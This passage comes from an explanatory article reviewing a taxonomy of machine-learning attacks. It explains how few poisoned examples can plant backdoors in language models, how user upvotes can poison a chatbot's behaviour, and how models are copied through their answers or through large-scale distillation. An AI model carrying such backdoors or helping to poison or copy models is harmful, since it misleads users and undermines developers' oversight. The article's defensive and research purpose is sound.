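The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary evaluations could miss the backdoor, much as Kaspersky's did.

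Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Anthropic cautions that this result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors, and the 2025 study did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that some do, and that attacks occasionally succeeded even when poisoned text made up only 0.0005% of the original data.

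The number 250 is not a universal threshold either. In *SilentCall* (2026), a fine-tuning backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it commonly took hold only with about 1,000 or more. This still supports measuring poisoning by the number of examples rather than their share of the data.

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The training set also contained correctly labeled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the team put the patch on new images of those four digits, the classifier called 9.8% of them sevens. After the team added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure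 rose to 60.5%. The model probably learned from the clean examples that the digits themselves were not sevens, which left the patch as the best explanation for the false labels.

Limiting an attacker's share of the data is not enough to prevent backdoors. A rule that no source may supply more than 0.1% of the data allows 250 examples in a set of 250,000, and 100,000 in a set of 100 million. A fixed cap per user works better, but with a cap of five examples, 50 accounts could still supply 250. None of these newer experiments used a spam filter, and Kaspersky varied only the poisoned share of its data, so how many poisoned examples a real filter would tolerate remains unknown. Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned examples.

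### Turning feedback against the innocent

Bursztein's main example of feedback weaponization is a 2017 campaign by users of the message board 4chan to lower the ratings of CNN's mobile app with thousands of one-star reviews. Digiday's *CNN’s mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters* traces the campaign to a July 5 thread titled "Operation: Mobile Assault". The app received more than 2,000 one-star reviews within nine hours. CNN released an update five days later, which reset the app's rating in Apple's store, but the campaign resumed and more than 95% of the new version's reviews gave one star.

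How much such a campaign lowers an app's rating depends on how the store calculates its averages. Two days after the thread appeared, Wyrich reported in *CNN apps on Android, Apple hit with flood of one-star reviews* that the Android app still averaged 3.8 stars, while Apple's rating for the current version had suffered most. Digiday later described the app as down to one star in both stores. In an invented example, 2,000 one-star reviews would lower a 4.0 average based on 50,000 ratings to about 3.9, but would lower a 4.0 average based only on a new version's 100 ratings to about 1.1.

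Bursztein also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He does not say whether anyone followed it successfully. Besides hurting competitors, attackers weaponize feedback to take revenge and cover their tracks.

One of Bursztein's two rules for limiting the damage is never to connect feedback directly to a penalty. The service should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals. This is hard when the reviewers are real people. Google worked with CNN to identify spammy reviews, but calling an app "fake news" did not break the rules of Google's app store. An authenticity check can remove bots, but the service must still decide whether a coordinated protest should count as a rating.

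The other rule is not to assume that whoever benefits from abuse is responsible for it. If a photo has hundreds of fake likes, its owner may not have bought them. Bursztein says Google saw countless cases of attackers promoting legitimate content, either to hide their own content among it or to get an innocent user punished. If a service automatically removed any photo with fake likes, attackers could cheaply get other people's photos removed by buying likes for them.

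Feedback can also have effects its senders did not intend. In 2020, opponents of Donald Trump gave his campaign's app more than 103,000 one-star reviews in Apple's store and lowered its rating to 1.2. But reviewers had to download the app first, and Fortune (2020) reported that the extra downloads pushed it up the store's rankings.

### Where the definitions strain

Not all of these cases are clearly data poisoning. A store can average one-star reviews without training a model, so the CNN campaign may have distorted only a rating. Kaspersky calls its first experiment model skewing, but the goal was to harm a legitimate company, an aim Bursztein associates with weaponization.

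| Case | What the attacker corrupts | Does it depend on training? | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail reports | Users' "not spam" votes | Partly; votes also affect sender reputation | Spam reaches the inbox |
| CNN app | Public ratings | No | A legitimate app looks bad |
| Kaspersky's skewing test | Automatically labeled mail | Yes | A legitimate company's mail goes into quarantine |
| SpamBayes dictionary attack | Incoming mail, correctly labeled as spam | Yes | Legitimate mail goes to the spam folder |

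The phrase "in the attacker's favor" is broad enough to make Kaspersky's test a case of skewing, since the attacker wants his rival's mail to disappear. Bursztein defines skewing mainly by its mechanism and weaponization mainly by its channel and victim, so one attack can be both. If competitors falsely report a company's newsletters as spam and the filter trains on those reports, they are weaponizing feedback and skewing the model. Nelson and colleagues avoid the overlap by asking separately whether an attack influences training and whether it aims to cause false positives or false negatives. Whether an attack influences training matters more to a defender. A golden dataset might catch the false newsletter reports before a new model goes live, but it could not have helped CNN, because there was no new model to test.

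### Allies who need checking

Bursztein tells designers to assume that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized to attack legitimate users and content." Two years earlier, *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (Bursztein, 2016) had called users "your best allies" because they want to keep a product clean, notice subtle abuse such as targeted spam, and grow in number with the service.

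The two pieces of advice are compatible because the 2016 post is about whether to collect feedback, and the 2018 warning is about how much power to give it. Most people who report a message may be honest even if a few attackers file most of the reports, as in the example of the capped votes. A service can respond to a burst of complaints by examining the account instead of closing it automatically. However, every check delays action against real abuse, and Taylor and colleagues note that phishing campaigns can change by the hour.

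Services that train language models on users' ratings face the same choice. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user could change such a model's behavior for everyone with only prompts and the ordinary feedback buttons. The user prompts the model until it produces a false statement, then upvotes that answer and downvotes the alternatives. When the developer trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the falsehood to other people. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts and false financial news, and to make the model write less secure code.

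## Model stealing, and how the classification compares and was received

Bursztein uses "model stealing" for attacks that aim to copy a model or learn facts about the people in its training data, rather than make it give a wrong answer. In model reconstruction, the attacker queries a model and trains a substitute on its answers. A spammer who copies a spam filter this way can test messages in private. In membership inference, which Bursztein calls membership leakage, the attacker finds out whether a given record was in the training data, which can expose a patient's diagnosis.

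### Copying a model through its answers

A logistic model is among the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

An attacker who sees the exact probability can invert the logistic function, because ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*. Each answer gives one linear equation in the weights *w* and the bias *b*. A model with *d* features has *d* + 1 of these unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries reveal them all.

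The made-up filter scores two features, giving 4 points for a dubious link and 3 for a sales phrase, and blocks a message at 5 points. Written as a logistic model, it has a constant of −5 and blocks any message with a probability of at least 0.5, and an attacker can copy it with three queries.

| Test message | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
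| Neither feature | 0.0067 | −5 | The constant is −5 |
| Link only | 0.2689 | −1 | A link adds 4 |
| Sales phrase only | 0.1192 | −2 | A phrase adds 3 |

He can now work out, without another query, that a message with both features would score 0.88 and that the filter would block it.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models they had trained on public data as stand-ins for commercial ones. Copying a two-class logistic model took 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. On Google's prediction service, 41 queries would have cost less than ten cents. The team also copied its own models hosted with Amazon and another provider, BigML.

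If the service returns only labels, the attacker has to work by trial and error, training a substitute model on the first answers, querying the service on inputs where the substitute's predictions are least certain, and then retraining it. Bursztein describes much the same process. The query counts below are averages from Tramèr and colleagues, and the last two columns apply a limit of one query a minute per account.

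| Model | Service returns | Queries | Agreement with original | One account | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic | Probabilities | 41 | 100% | 41 minutes | Under a minute |
| Two-class logistic | Labels | 827 | Over 99% | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| Small neural network | Probabilities | 5,410 | Over 99.9% | 4 days | 54 minutes |
| Small neural network | Labels | 108,200 | 99.2% | 75 days | 18 hours |

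Hiding the probabilities meant that copying took about 20 times as many queries in both cases and produced a slightly worse copy. Rounding them helped less. Probabilities rounded to four or five decimal places were still precise enough for the attacker, and even with two or three places the attack worked much better than with labels alone. These networks had a single hidden layer of 20 units, so the figures are a poor guide to what it would take to copy a large modern one.

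Bursztein writes that a recent paper showed that such attacks are effective against most algorithms, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Tramèr and colleagues do not support the claim about random forests. They copied single decision trees but did not test combined models, which they suspected would be harder to copy accurately.

Gmail's spam filter would be harder to copy than any of these models, because an outsider sees only which folder a message lands in and cannot set features such as the sender's reputation at will. But even a rough copy that shows which changes lower a message's spam score would save a spammer many attempts on the real filter.

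### Finding out who was in the training data

Models often give more confident answers on examples they trained on than on new ones, usually because they have partly memorized them. Membership inference exploits that difference. The attacker cannot tell directly what counts as suspiciously confident, since he does not know which records the target model trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this with shadow models:

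1. The attacker trains several models of his own to imitate the target, using similar data. He knows exactly which records each one trained on.
2. He runs records through these shadow models and labels each output "in" or "out", depending on whether the record was in that model's training data.
3. He trains a further classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart.
4. He submits the record he cares about to the target and gives the target's output to that classifier.

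On models trained with 10,000 retail records each, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's training service and 74% against Amazon's. When the team had no real data for the shadow models and generated records by querying the target, accuracy against Google was still 90%. The attack's accuracy on Texas hospital records was above 70%. If a model's training data came only from patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that the person has it.

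Even a highly accurate attack can wrongly flag many people if few of the candidates were in the data. Suppose 10,000 of a million people were in the data, and the attack is right 94% of the time for both members and non-members. It would correctly flag 9,400 members, but also 59,400 people who were not in the data. The attack is therefore more dangerous when the attacker already has reason to suspect that a particular person was in the data.

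Copying a model can also help an attacker get at its training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model, then used the copy to reconstruct recognizable faces of the 40 people in the original model's training data. This took about a twentieth of the queries an earlier method would have needed to reconstruct all 40 faces from the original.

### How PATE hides one record

Bursztein names one defense against model stealing, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), and calls it the best known. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. PATE splits the sensitive data into non-overlapping parts and trains a separate model, a teacher, on each part. Each teacher then votes on the class of a new input. PATE adds random noise to each class's vote count and returns the class with the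 highest noisy count.

Each record is in only one part, so changing it can change at most one teacher's vote. *Privacy and machine learning* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2018) describes a demonstration with 250 teachers, where the noise typically moves each count by about 20 votes. The example below uses those settings for an invented medical diagnosis. One patient's record makes the teacher that trained on it vote "cancer" instead of "healthy".

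| Teachers' opinion | Patient's record | Healthy : cancer | Chance that PATE answers "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement | Left out | 215 : 35 | 99.966% |
| Strong agreement | Included | 214 : 36 | 99.963% |
| Near tie | Left out | 126 : 124 | 52.5% |
| Near tie | Included | 125 : 125 | 50% |

One vote makes almost no difference when the teachers agree. If they are nearly tied, one vote could decide a plain count, but the noise makes the result close to a coin toss with or without the patient's record.

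Differential privacy, the standard that PATE meets, makes this precise. A procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

With the noise in the example, a single vote has an *ε* of 0.1 and a *δ* of 0. Changing one record can therefore raise or lower the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1.

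But *ε* grows with every answer. By a simple calculation, it reaches about 26 after 1,000 votes, which allows a factor in the hundreds of billions and so guarantees almost no privacy. PATE therefore has a last step, which Bursztein's short description leaves out. The teachers label a limited number of public examples, and a new model, the student, trains on those labels. Only the student is deployed, and it can answer any number of queries without further loss of privacy because it never had access to the sensitive records.

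Papernot and colleagues also found a way to calculate a tighter *ε* when the teachers strongly agree. It was 2.04 for a student that reads handwritten digits with 98.00% accuracy, and 8.19 for one that reads house numbers in photographs with 90.66% accuracy. Ignoring the very small *δ*, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the data could become at most about 88% sure in the first case. In the second, the guarantee would allow the attacker to become nearly certain, although a real attacker might learn far less. PATE therefore does defend against membership inference, but the strength of its guarantee depends on the task.

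### A private model is still easy to copy

PATE does not stop anyone from copying the student. Users see its answers, and an attacker can train a substitute on them, as with any other model. Papernot and colleagues designed the student to keep the training data private even if the student's parameters became public, whereas a company worried about model stealing needs to keep the model itself secret.

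Tramèr and colleagues make the same point with an extreme example. A training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover those weights with the same few queries as before. They suggest that noise designed to hide the parameters, rather than the training records, might work better, but leave open how to do it. PATE's student model is also a copy in a sense, since it learns to imitate the teacher models from their answers.

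Copying would be harder if the teachers answered users directly, because their answers would be noisy and, as Papernot and Goodfellow explain, the service would have to cap the total number of queries across all users to protect privacy. But the student's purpose is to remove that cap, so Bursztein's recommendation fits only membership inference. His advice against adversarial inputs, to reveal little and limit probing, suits model reconstruction better, though he does not repeat it there.

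### Copying by the million

In February 2026, American AI companies reported copying on a scale that tests this advice, done by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Just Security counts three American developers that disclosed such campaigns that month, including OpenAI, which told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

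The companies making these accusations have commercial interests, and Anthropic also presents its findings as support for the chip export controls it favors. It says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Distillation is a legitimate technique that AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models, and Fortune (2026) noted that it is hard to say where standard industry practice begins.

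Anthropic's figures show why limits on each account do little against a well-funded attacker. The average was around 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer sending ten prompts a day would reach in ten weeks. Usage varied widely, and Moonshot, which used only hundreds of accounts, must have averaged more than 3,000 prompts from each. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Bursztein had described this kind of market in accounts as a side effect of rate limits.

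Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for instance, shared payment methods and sent similar requests with coordinated timing. An ordinary prompt asking for careful data analysis becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns, tightened checks on the kinds of account that copiers most often abused, and begun sharing technical evidence with other companies. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

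That last aim is difficult, and it exposes a limit to Bursztein's advice about revealing little. A spam filter can hide its score because users only need their mail sorted, but a chatbot's customers pay for the same detailed answers that a copier wants. DeepSeek even prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A company distilling a chatbot also has a different goal from the one Tramèr and colleagues studied. It wants its own model to become more capable, and does not need it to agree with the original on every input.

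### Placing the types on other maps

Bursztein's classification is simpler than the one researchers had been using. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, asked three separate questions about an attack:

- **Influence:** does it alter training (causative) or only exploit the trained model (exploratory)?
- **Violation:** does it let harmful items through (integrity) or block legitimate ones (availability)?
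- **Specificity:** is it aimed at a particular item (targeted) or a broad class (indiscriminate)?

The combinations give eight kinds of attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a newer taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. According to the OECD's summary, this taxonomy adds privacy to the properties an attacker may violate, and also takes into account the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. For models that make predictions, such as classifiers, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, which correspond closely to Bursztein's three classes.

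| Bursztein's type | Influence | Violation | Specificity | Closest NIST class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Exploratory | Integrity | Either | Evasion |
| Model skewing | Causative | Usually integrity | Either | Poisoning |
| Feedback weaponization | Causative only if the model trains on the feedback | Availability | Usually targeted | Poisoning, if the model trains on the feedback |
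| Model reconstruction | Exploratory | No place | No clear place | Privacy |
| Membership inference | Exploratory | No place | Targeted at a record | Privacy |

Model stealing does not fit well into Barreno and colleagues' scheme because they define a violation by the classifier's mistakes, and a model can be stolen without making any. But Kaspersky's attempt to get a rival's mail quarantined, which has features of both of Bursztein's types of poisoning, fits easily as a causative, targeted attack on availability.

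They also describe a form of skewing that needs no feedback button. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same nine distinct words, so a filter that only checks which words appear cannot tell them apart. If it learns to accept the harmless version, it will accept the sales pitch too.

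Bursztein's contribution is mostly practical. Barreno and colleagues illustrate their scheme with hypothetical scenarios and experiments on a spam filter, whereas Bursztein reports attacks on services in use. He also names feedback abuse separately, which helps people who run such services, because a team that thinks only about training data might overlook it.

Backdoors are the clearest gap in Bursztein's scheme for classifiers. They count as causative attacks in Barreno and colleagues' terms, but they are a poor fit for his definition of skewing, since ordinary inputs still get the same verdicts. He also leaves out supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software or a model that others download. His advice to protect new products with pretrained models and public datasets makes that risk more relevant. In a draft list of the ten main machine learning security problems, OWASP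 (2023) gives the example of an attacker who uploads an altered version of a popular programming library to a public repository.

NIST's classes for generative AI, which produces text or images, include supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of AI agents. Bursztein's 2018 overview doesn't cover these, but that is at most a minor fault because it is about spam and fraud classifiers. A spam filter outputs a score, so a user can't use it to write malware, for example.

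### Reposts and borrowed terms

Data Science Central and Machine Learning Times, two websites for people who work with data, reposted Bursztein's post in 2018, and he still lists it on his own site. When Kaspersky later attacked its own spam filter, it used the term "model skewing" and recommended nearly the same three defenses as Bursztein had, which may reflect his influence.

"Model Skewing" is also the eighth category in OWASP's 2023 list, which the project page still describes as a draft. The entry describes an attacker who manipulates the distribution of the training data. Its example is a loan applicant who gives a bank's model fake feedback showing that high-risk applicants got loans in the past. Its defenses include checking that feedback is authentic, which Bursztein recommends as a defense against feedback weaponization. The entry lists no references, so there is no basis for crediting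 him with the term. OWASP lists skewing separately from data poisoning, while Bursztein treats it as a subtype. OWASP also separates model theft from membership inference, which he groups together.

A blog post on model skewing by Payatu, a security company, uses the example of a spam filter retrained on users' feedback. Academic teaching seems to have followed the older scheme instead. eCampusOntario's *Categories of Attacks*, a chapter in an online textbook, still sorts attacks by influence, specificity and security violation, and cites Barreno and colleagues for that scheme.

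There is little sign that researchers have built on the post's classification or criticized it in detail. Bursztein wrote the post as an introduction and reported no new experiments, so they had few results to test.
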